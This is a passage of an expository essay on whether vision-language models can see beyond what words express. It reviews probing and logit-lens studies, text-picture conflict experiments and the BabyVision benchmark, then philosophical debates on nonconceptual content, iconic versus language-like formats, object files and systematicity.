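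The probe ignored the model's answer and compared the internal states for the two pictures. For each patch *a* in the reference region *R*, it found the most similar patch *b* in a candidate region *C*, then added up these best similarities:

score(*C*) = Σₐ∈*R* max_*b*∈*C* sim(*a*, *b*).

If the reference covers two patches whose best matches score 0.9 and 0.8 in candidate A, and 0.7 and 0.6 in candidate B, A wins with a total of 1.7 to B's 1.3. Shahgir and colleagues ran this comparison at every layer of the language model and reported the best layer.

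The first test used photographs of ordinary objects. Some of the points the models had to match had well-known names, such as a bicycle's pedal, and others did not, such as the joint between two tubes of its frame. The test had more than 11,000 questions of each kind. The models did better on named points, but a pedal is also more distinctive than a joint, so names might not be the reason.

Shahgir and colleagues therefore made simpler pictures. One set contained ten common shapes, such as stars and circles, and another contained "squiggles", which a program drew as smooth curves through random points. They also compared the faces of celebrities that each model could identify with faces invented by an image generator. The same generator produced all the pictures in this test, so the models could not use its quirks to find the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Qwen3-VL-8B,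 a model with 8 billion parameters.

| | Direct answer | With written reasoning | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named points on objects | 53.8 | 65.3 | 68.6 |
| Unnamed points on objects | 40.3 | 47.9 | 61.6 |
| Familiar shapes | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Unfamiliar shapes | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 |
| Recognised faces | 83.9 | 85.2 | 92.8 |
| Invented faces | 65.7 | 63.8 | 74.1 |

The model almost never failed on familiar shapes, so it could evidently follow the task and find the labels. On unfamiliar shapes, the probe beat the direct answer by 29 percentage points. The language model therefore contained much of the information needed to match the squiggles but failed to use it. The gap was even larger for the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, which scored 40.2 per cent with direct answers and 89.3 per cent with the probe.

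Written reasoning made Qwen3-VL-8B much worse at matching squiggles, though it improved the two Gemma models' scores by 2 to 3 points. An example from a smaller version of the Qwen model suggests why it can do harm. That model wrote that the reference squiggle had a "roof-like" structure at the top, claimed that only one candidate shared it, and chose that candidate, which was wrong. People can also become worse at recognising a face after describing it, but they usually no longer have the face in front of them, while the model still has the picture.

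The face results are weaker evidence that the model has information it doesn't use. The probe beat the better of Qwen3-VL-8B's two answers by similar margins, 7.6 points for celebrities and 8.4 for invented people. Most of the difference between celebrities and invented people was already present in the probe's scores. The invented people may have looked more alike. Alternatively, recognising someone may make the internal states for that person more distinctive. This is possible because the probe measures states inside the language model, where a name could already have had an effect.

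### Names in the middle layers

Shahgir and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens to look for such names. A language model chooses a word by comparing its final internal state with a list of weights for each word in the vocabulary. The logit lens makes the same comparison at an earlier layer, as though the model had to answer there:

word = the *t* that maximises *u*ₜ · *h*,

where *h* is the internal state of one patch at some layer and *u*ₜ contains the weights for word *t*.

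In Gemma 3, the lens returned unrelated words such as "and" for a patch of a star up to about layer 30. Over the next few layers it returned "triangle", "reddish" and "pointed", then "star" at about layer 34 and later "five", presumably for the number of points. For a photograph of the singer Jungkook, it returned his name and then that of his band, BTS. For a patch of one squiggle, it returned "legs".

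To compare many pictures, the researchers collected the words that the lens found for each object and measured how much two objects' sets differed:

distance = 1 − (number of words in both sets) / (number of words in either set).

If the words for one object are "star", "pointed" and "red" and the words for another are "circle", "round" and "red", the two sets share one of five distinct words, so the distance between them is 0.8. The distance was larger on average for familiar shapes and recognised faces than for unfamiliar ones.

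This shows that the model names familiar things internally, even when nobody has asked it to. It shows less about how the model represents squiggles, because the lens can only detect words and would miss a precise representation of a squiggle's outline that corresponds to no word. The probe's high scores suggest that the model has such a representation.

### Learning names and learning to compare

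If missing names cause the failures, supplying names should help. Shahgir and colleagues trained two small models to name ten squiggles. The models saw the training pictures one at a time, with at most two shapes in each, so they did not practise matching shapes across pictures. Some models learned ordinary nouns as names, such as "cup" and "brick", while others learned human names or random strings such as "0QK2Z2". The researchers then repeated the direct matching test.

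| | Qwen3-VL-2B | Gemma 3, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.0 | 30.5 |
| Random strings | 62.8 | 65.1 |
| Human names | 70.2 | 41.0 |
| Ordinary nouns | 86.0 | 50.5 |

Every set of names helped. When allowed to reason in writing, the trained Qwen model would identify both the reference and one of the candidates as a brick, then choose that candidate. The probe's scores also rose, so learning names had changed the internal states as well as how the model used them.

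Part of the improvement may have come from practice. The models had seen the ten squiggles many times, and any training that required them to distinguish the shapes might have helped. The type of name still made a large difference with the same shapes, but the two models did best with different types. Shahgir and colleagues suggest that the number of tokens in a name may matter, since an ordinary noun took one token and a random string nearly five.

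Training on the matching task worked better than teaching names. After training on 1,000 pairs of pictures with squiggles, Qwen3-VL-2B correctly matched 98.7 per cent of new squiggles of the same complexity. It also matched up to 99.4 per cent of small mazes, which have straight walls and look nothing like squiggles. It had no names for the new squiggles or the mazes, and the words the logit lens found were less distinctive than those in the model that had learned ordinary nouns. The best explanation is that it had learned to compare shapes directly.

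The model's accuracy fell to 61.4 per cent for the most complicated squiggles and 62.8 per cent for the largest mazes. The training also improved matching on photographs, but more for named points (from 36.6 to 52.3 per cent) than for unnamed ones (from 32.4 to 38.1 per cent). Learning to compare shapes would not obviously explain this difference alone, so the model may also have become better at using the names it already had.

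Shahgir and colleagues conclude that names are sufficient but not necessary for good performance, and that models learn to rely on them in training. The results on squiggles and mazes support this well. They also count against the view that a network connected to a language model can see only what its vocabulary covers. Ordinary training mostly requires models to produce words, and seems to give them little practice in comparing pictures without words.

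### When the text contradicts the picture

Names help a model match things, but words can also draw it away from what the picture shows. Xie and Alanwar measured this with a method from research on human perception, in which people receive two slightly conflicting cues to the same quantity. They gave six vision-language models a picture of a marker on a ruled line from 0 to 1 and a sentence stating the marker's position. They varied how blurred the marker was and how precise the sentence was. On conflict trials, the stated position differed from the pictured one by 0.05 or 0.10.

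An ideal observer gives more weight to the more reliable source. If errors follow a bell curve, the best weight for the picture is

*w* = *σ*ₜ² / (*σ*ᵥ² + *σ*ₜ²),

where *σ*ᵥ is the typical error when the model has only the picture and *σ*ₜ the typical error when it has only the text. If these are 0.05 and 0.10, the picture should get a weight of 0.8. For a marker at 0.40 in the picture and 0.50 in the text, the best estimate is 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.42. Xie and Alanwar worked backwards from the models' answers to find the weights they had actually used.

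All six models gave the picture more weight when it was more reliable, but most adjusted too little. A slope of 1 would mean that a model's weights rose as fast as the ideal ones. The slopes ranged from 0.99 for two Qwen models to 0.23 for Phi-4-multimodal, a small Microsoft model. These slopes overstate how well the models did, because the ideal observer treated a sentence such as "between 0.4 and 0.6" as a bell curve, although the sentence rules out everything outside that range. After this was corrected, the slopes fell to between 0.82, for Qwen3-VL-32B, and 0.11, for Phi-4-multimodal. Qwen3-VL-8B, the model that had trouble with squiggles, had a slope of 0.43.

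A model could have a good slope without blending the two sources. Between 39 and 78 per cent of answers were exactly the midpoint of the range given in the text, so an average weight of 0.3 on the picture could mean that the model copied the text on most trials and read the picture on the rest. When the researchers removed the ruler, which made the position hard to read, five of the models gave the picture almost no weight (0.00 to 0.07), although an ideal observer would have given it 0.02 to 0.20. But with a clear picture and an exact sentence, Qwen3-VL-32B relied too much on the picture.

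Four of the six models use language models from the same family, so the results may not hold widely. The results also concern a sentence in the question, which a model might reasonably treat as something the user knows. A second experiment avoided this problem by using only knowledge the models already had. Xie and Alanwar recoloured objects in photographs, for example turning a banana purple, and asked what colour either "the banana" or "the object" was.

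The models mostly relied on the picture, naming the colour shown in clear photographs 64 to 79 per cent of the time. Using the word "banana" lowered the probability of that answer by 4 to 9 percentage points. Naming objects with no usual colour, such as cups and umbrellas, had no such effect. As the researchers removed colour from the photographs, the name's relative influence grew in five of the six models. It can be sensible for people to rely on expectations when the evidence is poor, and the same may be true of these models. But a clear photograph of a purple banana is good evidence of its colour, and the name still made a small difference.

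### A test without much to name

*Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, January 2026) tested a wider range of visual skills. The BabyVision test has 388 questions, each about a different picture. The tasks include finding two identical figures among many similar ones, following a tangled line, counting stacked blocks and completing a pattern. The researchers chose tasks from children's textbooks and tests of visual development, and removed pictures that depended on reading or cultural knowledge.

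Sixteen adults answered 94.1 per cent of the questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best of the leading models, scored 49.7 per cent, while GPT-5.2 scored 34.4 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2 per cent. Gemini was correct 30 per cent of the time when following a maze and 20.5 per cent of the time when counting blocks. The adults scored 95 and 100 per cent on these tasks.

Twenty children in each of four age groups took a shorter, 20-question version during a school lesson. Gemini did better than the three-year-olds but about 20 points worse than the six-year-olds, a gap of about four questions. This comparison is much less firm than the one with adults, because the test was so short and all the children came from a single school population.

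Chen and colleagues blamed a "verbalization bottleneck", in which models turn pictures into language before reasoning and lose whatever language cannot express. In one of their supporting examples, Gemini described the missing piece of a hexagonal pattern in terms of "shoulders" and a "neck", then chose the wrong piece. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,400 similar questions, rewarding correct answers reached through written reasoning. Its overall score rose from 13.1 to 17.9 per cent, but its score for following lines and paths fell slightly, from 10.8 to 9.6. They think that score fell because winding lines are especially hard to put into words.

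The bottleneck explanation is too sweeping. The models receive patch lists and can work on them without words, and Shahgir and colleagues showed that training can teach even a small model to compare shapes directly. Written reasoning also helped a little on BabyVision overall. The version of the largest Qwen model trained to reason at length scored 22.2 per cent, compared with 19.5 per cent for the ordinary version. The failures might also have other causes, such as a vision network that never encoded the relevant detail. Chen and colleagues did not probe the models' internal states, so their test can't show how often each cause was responsible.

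Scores rose quickly after January. In July 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the figures below for five newer models in *Kimi K3*. This time the models could write and run Python programs while answering. ZeroBench is a separate set of very hard questions about pictures, on which a model gets credit if any of five attempts is right.

| | BabyVision, with Python | ZeroBench, without Python | ZeroBench, with Python |
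|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.5 | 23 | 46 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.9 | 17 | 35 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 23 | 41 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.6 | 22 | 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.2 | 17 | 34 |

By November 2026, several models had passed 90 per cent on BabyVision with Python, and the best had matched the adults.

The January models did not have Python, so the rise reflects both better models and a different way of answering. Moonshot AI listed BabyVision scores only with Python. In its ZeroBench results, Python roughly doubled every model's score, which suggests that the tool can matter a great deal. It added only 5 to 9 points on questions about scientific charts, where scores were already above 80. It is therefore unknown how much of the BabyVision improvement came from better vision.

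### Looking at a picture with code

A model can use Python to inspect a picture in several ways. The simplest is to crop a small region, enlarge it, and pass it back through the vision network. If the network uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a mark 8 pixels wide fills at most half the width of one patch. Enlarging the mark four times makes it 32 pixels wide, so it covers at least two patches in each direction and the network can encode more of its shape.

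A program can also measure things itself. To count dark objects on a light background, it can replace every pixel darker than some threshold with 1 and every other pixel with 0. A tiny picture might become

0 1 1 0 0
0 1 0 0 1
0 0 0 1 1

The program starts at any 1, marks every 1 that it can reach by moving up, down, left or right, and counts the marked group as one object. Then it starts again from an unmarked 1. Here it finds two objects of three pixels each. It can solve a maze in much the same way, by spreading out from the entrance one step at a time until it reaches the exit and then tracing its steps back.

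These procedures are exact only if someone sets them up correctly. With the wrong threshold, they treat a shadow as an object. If two lines of the same colour cross, the counting program treats them as one object, and something else has to determine which branch continues which line. The model therefore has to look at the picture to choose a suitable program, and may have to look at the result to detect that the program has failed.

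A model can learn to work this way from text. According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot AI first trained an earlier model on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed pictures and text. In the next stage, its example solutions contained only text, and the model learned to handle images by writing Python. It could then do the same with real pictures. The model had already learned from a vast number of images, so it didn't learn to see from text alone. It learned from the text what to do with a picture, much as a sighted person learns to use a microscope from a written manual.

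Whether success with code counts as perception depends on what the code does. When a program crops an image, it gives the vision network a better view, but the network still does the seeing. When a program counts groups of pixels, the program itself produces the answer by applying explicit rules to discrete values, which fits Newell and Simon's definition of a symbolic system. A programmer born blind could run the same program and get the right number, given a description of the picture's background and colours, so the number alone is poor evidence that whoever ran the program saw anything.

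A model's use of tools doesn't show that the system as a whole can't see. The system gets the right answers from pixels, and people who use rulers or trace mazes with a finger can see too. These models also write a new procedure for each picture after looking at it, whereas the programs of Roberts and Waltz in the 1960s and 1970s used procedures fixed in advance for one kind of scene. But adults can usually follow a tangled line without writing a program. If a model can do so only by writing one, then symbolic work on measurements is making up for a weakness in its vision network or in how it uses that network. Only tests without tools can show whether that weakness remains.

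### Reasoning in pictures and hidden states

People often solve puzzles of this kind by drawing on the page. Chen and colleagues adapted 280 BabyVision questions to test whether image generators could do the same. Each answer was a mark on the picture, such as a circle around the odd one out or a path through the maze. The best generator, Nano Banana Pro, got 18.3 per cent right. It found the odd one out in 35 per cent of cases but never correctly drew a path through a maze or traced a tangled line.

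These scores aren't directly comparable with those of models that answered in words, because the questions and marking differed. But they do show that drawing an answer is not enough to avoid the difficulty. A generator must work out where a line goes before it can trace it, and the generators tested were trained mainly to make pictures.

Training a model to plan in images can help. Xie and Alanwar describe Visual Planning, a system trained by reinforcement learning to plan by producing a sequence of images. It did better on spatial tasks than planning in text. A picture of the next step shows every position, while a written description has to include each one that might matter later.

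Another approach is to reason without words or pictures. When a language model reasons in writing, it chooses one token at each step, and the program feeds only that token back in. Suppose the model is following a line to a crossing, and its internal state gives "left" a probability of 55 per cent and "right" 45 per cent. Once it has written "left", the text does not show that "right" was almost as likely. A system called Coconut feeds the internal state itself back in as the next input. According to Xie and Alanwar, this state can represent several possible next steps at once, so the model can explore them together instead of committing to one early.

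Keeping several possibilities open might also avoid the early, firm decisions that made Waltz's programs fail. But Coconut's advantage appeared in reasoning tasks, which doesn't show whether it would help a model follow a line through a crossing. Another practical drawback is that people can't read hidden states, whereas when a model wrote about a "roof-like" squiggle, anyone could see where its reasoning had gone wrong.

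## Can words express everything perception represents?

The word "roof-like" fits many different outlines, so a reader can't tell from it exactly what a squiggle looks like. Dretske (1981), in *Sensation and Perception*, argued that seeing differs from believing in a similar way. In his example, a listener who is told "The cup has coffee in it" learns nothing else about the cup. A photograph can't show this without also showing roughly how much coffee there is, how dark it is, and the cup's size, shape and colour.

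### Analog and digital coding

According to the philosopher Dretske, the sentence "The cup has coffee in it" carries that fact in digital form, while a photograph of the cup carries it in analog form. A signal carries the fact that something is F in digital form if it carries no information about that thing beyond its being F and what follows from that. A more specific signal carries the fact in analog form. Engineers use the same terms to distinguish discrete signals from continuous ones, but Dretske's distinction concerns only how specific a signal is. By his definition, even a photograph from a digital camera shows the coffee in analog form.

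Pictures often have to be specific where words don't. A speaker can say that a yellow ball lies between a red one and a blue one without saying which of the two is on the left, but a painter has to put one of them on the left.

Dretske used a device for novice drivers to show how a system converts analog information into digital form. A speedometer registers any of 100 speeds, from 0 to 99 miles per hour, and a converter plays one of four tones, for speeds of 0 to 14, 15 to 24, 25 to 49 and 50 to 99. At 43 miles per hour, the driver hears the third tone. If all the speeds are equally likely, the speedometer reading carries log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of information. The third tone narrows 100 possibilities to 25, so it carries log₂ (100/25) = 2 bits. The average for all four tones is about 1.7 bits. The converter discards most of the information, but it classifies the speeds by responding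 in the same way to different ones, such as 32 and 43 miles per hour.

In this account, perception is like the speedometer and belief is like the tones. A child who can't yet recognise daffodils may see them in more detail than her short-sighted teacher. To recognise them, the child needs a way of sorting the information she already has, not more information from the flowers.

Dretske supported the account with an experiment George Sperling published in 1960. People saw an array of nine or more letters for a twentieth of a second and could name only three or four. But a marker that appeared 150 milliseconds after the letters disappeared could change which ones they named, so information about more than four letters must have outlasted the display. This is good evidence that people take in more than they can report. It doesn't show that they see anything words can't express, since every letter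 has a name.

Dretske thought that an enormously complex sentence could in principle express everything in a picture. He imagined a buzzer that sounds only when a scene exactly like the one in the picture occurs. The buzzer would carry the same information as the picture without resembling a picture. He therefore did not infer from the richness of experience that people have pictures in their heads.

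### More shades than concepts

An enormous sentence is of little use to someone who lacks the concepts to understand it. According to conceptualists, such a person could not have the experience either. As *Demonstrative concepts without reidentification* (2006) defines their view, a person can experience an object, property or relation only by possessing and exercising a concept for it. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the philosopher Gareth Evans doubted that people have "as many colour concepts as there are shades of colour" that they can tell apart. His doubt leads to this argument:

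1. If experience is wholly conceptual, a person can experience two shades as different only by having a concept for each.
2. People can see differences between far more shades than they have colour concepts for.
3. So some of what experience represents is not conceptual.

Philosophers call such content nonconceptual. In *Does Perception have a Nonconceptual Content?*, Peacocke (2001) defends the idea with examples in which even a full list of the properties a person perceives would leave something out. The same shape can look like a square or a diamond. If a pianist plays middle C and the F sharp above it together, a listener may hear the interval as an augmented fourth or a diminished fifth. The two sound different even to someone who has never learned music theory.

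These examples show that a person can experience something without having the concepts that would describe it. They don't show that anything in experience is beyond language, since music theorists have words for both ways of hearing the interval. Peacocke also leaves open whether a creature needs a public language to have concepts, so neither side of this debate has to hold that perceivers need one.

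### Pointing at a colour chip

In *Mind and World* (1994), the philosopher John McDowell replied that Evans had considered only general concepts, such as *lime* or *chartreuse*. A person looking at a colour chip can also think of its colour as "that shade". This demonstrative concept, which picks out its object by pointing, is as fine-grained as the experience. McDowell wanted experience to be conceptual because he thought that experiences justify beliefs, and that only something with conceptual content can do so.

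He added the condition that the ability to think of the shade must last for at least a short time after the chip has gone, because a real thought needs some distance from whatever makes it true. Wittgenstein gives an example that lacks this distance, a character who says "I know how tall I am" and puts his hand on top of his head to prove it.

Kelly (2001), in *Demonstrative Concepts and Experience*, turned this condition against McDowell:

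1. To have the concept *that shade*, a person must be able to re-identify the shade reliably.
2. A person could consistently see that two greens differ but, when shown one of them ten more times, say only five times that it was the one on the left.
3. Such a person would see the difference between the shades without having a demonstrative concept for each.

Kelly had not run this test. He compared failing it to dropping two paint chips and forgetting which one had looked better, and he thought such failures were common. But his argument required only that they be possible, because McDowell claimed that experience *must* be conceptual.

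One reply is that the person has a single experience of *that difference*, not two experiences of separate shades. Kelly wasn't sure how to answer this, though he suspected that people could also fail to re-identify differences. A conceptualist could instead drop the memory condition. Someone looking at a shade of red can think that it is darker than an apple and lighter than Burgundy wine, and this seems to be a thought about that exact shade even if they forget it a moment later. Kelly gives this example himself, but he keeps the condition because he thinks that if a person shown the same triangle ten times said only half the time that it was the shape from before, we would deny that they knew which shape it was. That seems too strict, because they may have known while looking at it.

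Peacocke's objection doesn't depend on memory. To think *that shape*, a person needs the general concept of shape, but a creature could see shapes without having that concept. Two people might also see a figure in the same way while one thinks of it as "that rectangle" and the other as "that straight-sided figure". And when a museum visitor looks at a vase and thinks "That is beautiful", meaning its colour and not its texture, the way the colour looks gives "that" its meaning. Since the experience explains the concept, it can't consist of that concept.

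This is the better argument against McDowell, but it doesn't answer his worry about justification. Heck (2007) rejects the premise of that worry in *Are There Different Kinds of Content?*, arguing that a perception can stand in a rational relation to a belief even if only the belief has conceptual content.

Whoever is right about concepts, the phrase "that shade" communicates little without a sample. A listener on the telephone learns only that the speaker means some shade. A paint manufacturer's code is more useful because it identifies one shade among thousands, but a customer who knows only the code will probably still ask to see a paint chip. People can refer to any shade they see, and can specify it with enough effort, but the listener has to learn what it looks like from something other than the words.

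### Content and format

A state's content is what it represents, and its format is the structure of the representation. Words may be able to express content whose format is nothing like language. A chess diagram is picture-like, for example, but written notation can give the position of every piece on it. Conversely, a visual system might have a language-like format, with a separate inner symbol for each of a million shades and rules for combining these with symbols for objects. English would still have no words for most of those shades.

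Block (2023), in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, goes further and holds that a perception and a thought can have the same content, or at least similar content. He uses "nonconceptual" to describe the state a person is in, not a special kind of content. Toribio, in *Compositionality, Iconicity, and Perceptual Nonconceptualism*, objects to treating the kind of content a representation has as independent of its structure. The coloured balls show how the two can be connected, because a picture-like format can't represent "between" while leaving open which ball is on the left. Content and format are still different, and inferring one from the other requires an argument.

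In 2007 the philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a test for an iconic format, which he called the picture principle. It says that if something is a picture, its parts are pictures of parts of the scene. Any piece cut from a photograph of a cup and a book shows a piece of the scene. But only some parts of a sentence contribute meanings of their own. In "The cup is to the left of the book", "the cup" and "the book" do, but "cup is to the" does not.

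Words can separate properties that a picture represents together. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The best game in town*, use the example of a pink square. Deleting "square" from the sentence "That is a pink square object" leaves "pink" in place. In a picture, the same region represents both the colour and the shape, so cutting out one also removes the other.

Block objects to Fodor's picture principle because a printed picture of an orange object may consist of red and yellow dots, and a single dot doesn't depict an orange part of anything. He prefers to define iconic representations by how they change. As the thing represented changes by degrees, the representation changes by corresponding degrees, and relations among the things represented have counterparts among the representations. A mercury thermometer fits this definition, since the column rises twice as far for an increase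 of ten degrees as for five. It doesn't fit Fodor's, because no part of the column is a picture of part of the temperature.

Fodor argued in 1975 that mental pictures could not work without descriptions. He used Wittgenstein's example of a picture of a man walking uphill, which could equally show him sliding down backwards, and concluded that a mental image needs something like an inner caption to determine what it represents. Block replies that the way the system uses the image can determine this. Sentences are ambiguous too, since the same marks could mean something else in another language, and their use also settles their meaning. Block's answer is more convincing, because if every representation needed a caption, the captions would need captions as well.

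### Turning a shape in the mind

Psychologists have tested whether people use an iconic format, mostly by studying mental imagery. In 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed eight people pairs of drawings of solid shapes made of cubes and asked whether the two shapes were the same. When the shapes matched, response time rose linearly with the angle between them, from about one second at 0 degrees to four seconds or more at 180, as if people were turning one shape in their minds until it lined up with the other.

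Stephen Kosslyn, Thomas Ball and Brian Reiser (1978) had people memorise a map of an imaginary island with seven landmarks. The participants then pictured the map, concentrated on one landmark, and pressed a button when they had mentally travelled to another. The farther apart the two landmarks were on the map, the longer this took. Kosslyn concluded that a mental image preserves distances much as a picture does.

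Zenon Pylyshyn, whose suggestion about coffee Smolensky took up, disagreed. His argument runs as follows:

1. People who receive an instruction to scan an imagined map take it as a request to act out what would happen if they looked at a real one.
2. They know that looking across a longer distance takes longer, even if they have never put this into words.
3. They therefore take longer when the distance is longer, whatever format they use to remember the map.

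On this explanation, the times reflect what people tacitly know about looking and don't show what format images have. Pylyshyn also reported that distance made no difference when people judged the direction of one landmark from another instead of travelling between them.

The reply explains the map results better than the results for solid shapes, because Shepard and Metzler's participants only had to decide whether two shapes matched. Ronald Finke and Steven Pinker (1982) also did not tell people to scan. After a pattern of dots disappeared, people saw an arrow and judged whether it pointed to where a dot had been. They still took longer when the dot had been further from the arrow. Tacit knowledge could explain this only if people chose, without prompting, to imitate a slow scan in a task they wanted to finish quickly.

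Even so, response times can't show whether the representation is picture-like. A computer program could store a shape as a list of coordinates and turn it five degrees at a time. It would need 12 steps for 60 degrees and 36 for 180, so its response times would rise in the same straight line without any picture. A system could also turn a picture halfway round in a single step, so each account needs a further assumption about why the turning is gradual.

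Imagining also differs from seeing, although Kosslyn and Pylyshyn each applied their view to both. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues, who defend a language-like format elsewhere in the mind, accept that at least some of the representations used in mental rotation and scanning seem to be iconic. They deny only that all perception is iconic.

### Seeing that something is not blue

Block holds that perception is by its nature iconic, nonconceptual and nonpropositional. Thought may use pictures at times, but its nature doesn't require them. By "nonpropositional" he means that perception lacks the structure of a statement, such as "The cup is blue", which a thinker can deny or join to another statement with "or". His main argument is this:

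1. If perception had the structure of statements, people should be able to see a cup as not blue, or as blue or red.
2. Nobody can. A person looking at a green cup may judge that it isn't blue, but the cup simply looks green.
3. So perception does not have the structure of statements.

The second premise is plausible. The first requires too much of a language-like format, because a system could combine symbols for things with symbols for colours without having any symbol for "not" or "or".

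Quilty-Dunn and colleagues revive Fodor's hypothesis of a language of thought and list six properties of a language-like format. Under their definition, a format can be more or less language-like depending on how many of these it has, and perhaps none of the six is strictly necessary.

| Mark | What it means |
|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | Separate parts represent a thing and each of its properties |
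| Role-filler independence | The part for the cup is the same whether the cup is on the left or on the right |
| Predicate–argument structure | A part for a property applies to a part for a thing, and the result is true or false |
| Logical operators | There are symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if" |
| Inferential promiscuity | The system can use the representation in automatic reasoning, without a public language |
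| Abstract content | A part can mean "bottle" without giving any particular shape or colour |

The hypothesis predicts that these six marks will tend to occur together. This could turn out to be false, because a format could easily have separate parts, for example, without representing anything abstract. But the hypothesis is hard to refute because its definition doesn't require any particular mark. If a representation lacks two of the six, defenders can still cite the other four as support.

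### Object files

The best test case for perception is the object file, a temporary visual record that tracks one object as it moves and stores some of its properties. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues use several kinds of experiment to argue that object files are language-like.

In one kind of experiment, people watch identical shapes drift around a screen and try to track a few of them. They can follow about four, even when the shapes pass behind barriers. They can also follow a shape when its colour changes, and sometimes when they have forgotten its properties altogether. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues infer that an object file, the mental record of a tracked object, has one part that picks out the object, much as the word "that" does, and other parts that represent its properties.

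Memory experiments suggest that the properties are also separate from one another. People can forget an object's colour while remembering its orientation, or remember a book's colour and forget whether it was open. They also swap properties, attributing one object's colour to another. Some of these effects persist while people repeat speech to themselves, so silent naming is unlikely to cause them.

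In a third type of experiment, two objects each briefly show a picture or a letter. The objects then move, and one shows a second item. People respond faster if this item matches what that object showed before. This happens even when the first item is a picture of an apple and the second is the word "apple", but not when the two items merely go together, such as bread and butter. The record therefore seems to contain something as abstract as *apple*. Infants too young to speak show a similar pattern. In a 2019 study by Melissa Kibbe and Alan Leslie, they failed to notice when the first of two hidden objects came back with different surface features, but they did notice when a face had become a ball.

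Quilty-Dunn and colleagues also claim that object files have something like the grammar of a sentence. "That round thing is red" uses roundness to pick out the thing and then adds its colour, while "That red thing is round" uses colour to pick it out and then adds its shape. An object's position usually helps determine whether people still treat it as the same object after it passes behind a barrier. Its colour is often stored in the file without helping to determine this. They therefore interpret position as part of the subject and colour as part of the predicate. They know of no research on whether object files contain anything like "not" or "or".

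### Replies from the iconic side

Block first replies, in his chapter on iconic and discursive formats, that researchers use "object file" sometimes for a nonconceptual record within perception and sometimes for a conceptual one. If people convert what they have seen into a more language-like form to remember it, the experiments on forgetting and swapping may concern that later form. The same could be true of the benefit that carries over from a picture of an apple to the word. This objection is serious because the original item is gone by the time people respond in these experiments.

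The objection doesn't apply to tracking, where the shapes are mostly in view. Block replies that a representation can refer to one particular thing without a separate part that does the referring. A painting of the Empire State Building is of that building because of the painter's intentions and the building's role in producing the painting, though no patch of paint means "that". Similarly, the way the visual system processes an iconic record could keep it attached to one moving shape. Tracking also breaks down when a thing stops behaving like a solid object, for example when it doesn't hold together as it moves. Block takes this to show that perceived properties matter to tracking, so tracking doesn't rely on a bare "that".

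He also allows iconic representations to have separate elements, such as the cylinder and handle of a mug. This makes his view more plausible but harder to distinguish from its rival. If an iconic record can contain an element that stays with one object while its colour and shape change, it has at least part of what Quilty-Dunn and colleagues mean by discrete constituents.

Independent forgetting doesn't require sentences either. Suppose the visual system keeps one picture-like map of the colours in a scene and another of the orientations. Damage to the colour map would leave the orientations intact, and confusion about position could attach a colour to the wrong object. In at least one tracking experiment, swaps occurred when objects came too close to each other, as this explanation predicts. The explanation works less well for *apple*, because no map of colours or orientations would represent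 a picture of an apple and the printed word as the same thing.

Lupyan, who proposed the label-feedback hypothesis, raises a different objection. In *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?* (2023), he argues that human cognition in general fits poorly with discrete constituents, role-filler independence and logical operators. If he is right, even thought is less language-like than both Block and his opponents suppose.

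### Maps with labels

The two sides agree on several points, despite their opposing slogans. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues accept that the mind may use many formats, and say that vision also relies on holistic, template-like views of objects. Block accepts that perception has compositional structure and denies only that any of it is like a sentence. He also allows for iconic formats outside perception, and *On Block's delineation of the border between seeing and thinking* (2024) argues that much of thought depends on them.

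A mixture of formats is therefore the most likely answer. Road maps show that such a mixture can work. A blue line traces a river's course, and the words along it give the river's name. The shapes of the letters don't represent the shape of the river, but people easily use the line and the words together.

Some evidence points to a similar mixture in vision. Gi-Yeul Bae and colleagues (2015) found that people reported colours as closer to the centre of their category than they really were, so an orangish red was reported as a more typical red. This happened even when the colour was still in view, so memory alone can't explain it. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues suggest that an object file stores both a category, such as *red*, and a rough estimate of the exact shade. The category behaves like a symbol, while the estimate varies by degrees, as Block's definition of an iconic representation requires.

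If vision records a red cup in this way, a speaker could express the category with an English word and the shade by pointing or with a number. Any part of the record that only keeps track of the cup would have no better translation than "that".

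## Does seeing objects and relations require symbolic structure?

To see a red cup on a blue book, a system has to link red to the cup and blue to the book, and represent the cup as being on top. Object files are one proposal for how people do this. According to a more general argument, any mind that can do this must use symbols, and a neural network can succeed only by becoming a symbolic system.

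### The argument from systematicity

The argument comes from Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They point out that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". Someone who had learned English by memorising an enormous phrase book might know one sentence and not the other, because a person can learn any page of a phrase book without the rest. Real speakers are never in this position. Fodor and Pylyshyn call such links between abilities systematicity, and they argue as follows:

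1. Thought is systematic. A mind that can represent A in some relation to B can also represent B in that relation to A.
2. The explanation is that the two representations consist of the same parts in different arrangements, and that mental processes respond to the arrangement.
3. If a network's representations lack such parts, nothing in its design makes it systematic.
4. If they have such parts, and the network's processes respond to their arrangement, the network is a symbolic system that happens to run on units and connections.
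5. So networks may explain how a brain carries out symbolic processing, but they are no alternative to it.

Fodor and Pylyshyn apply this to perception too. An animal with unsystematic perception could learn to choose the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle, but no training would teach it to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. They offer no experiments, but are "prepared to bet" that animals are not usually like this. They allow for exceptions such as the shape of a predator, which an animal may recognise as an unanalysed whole.

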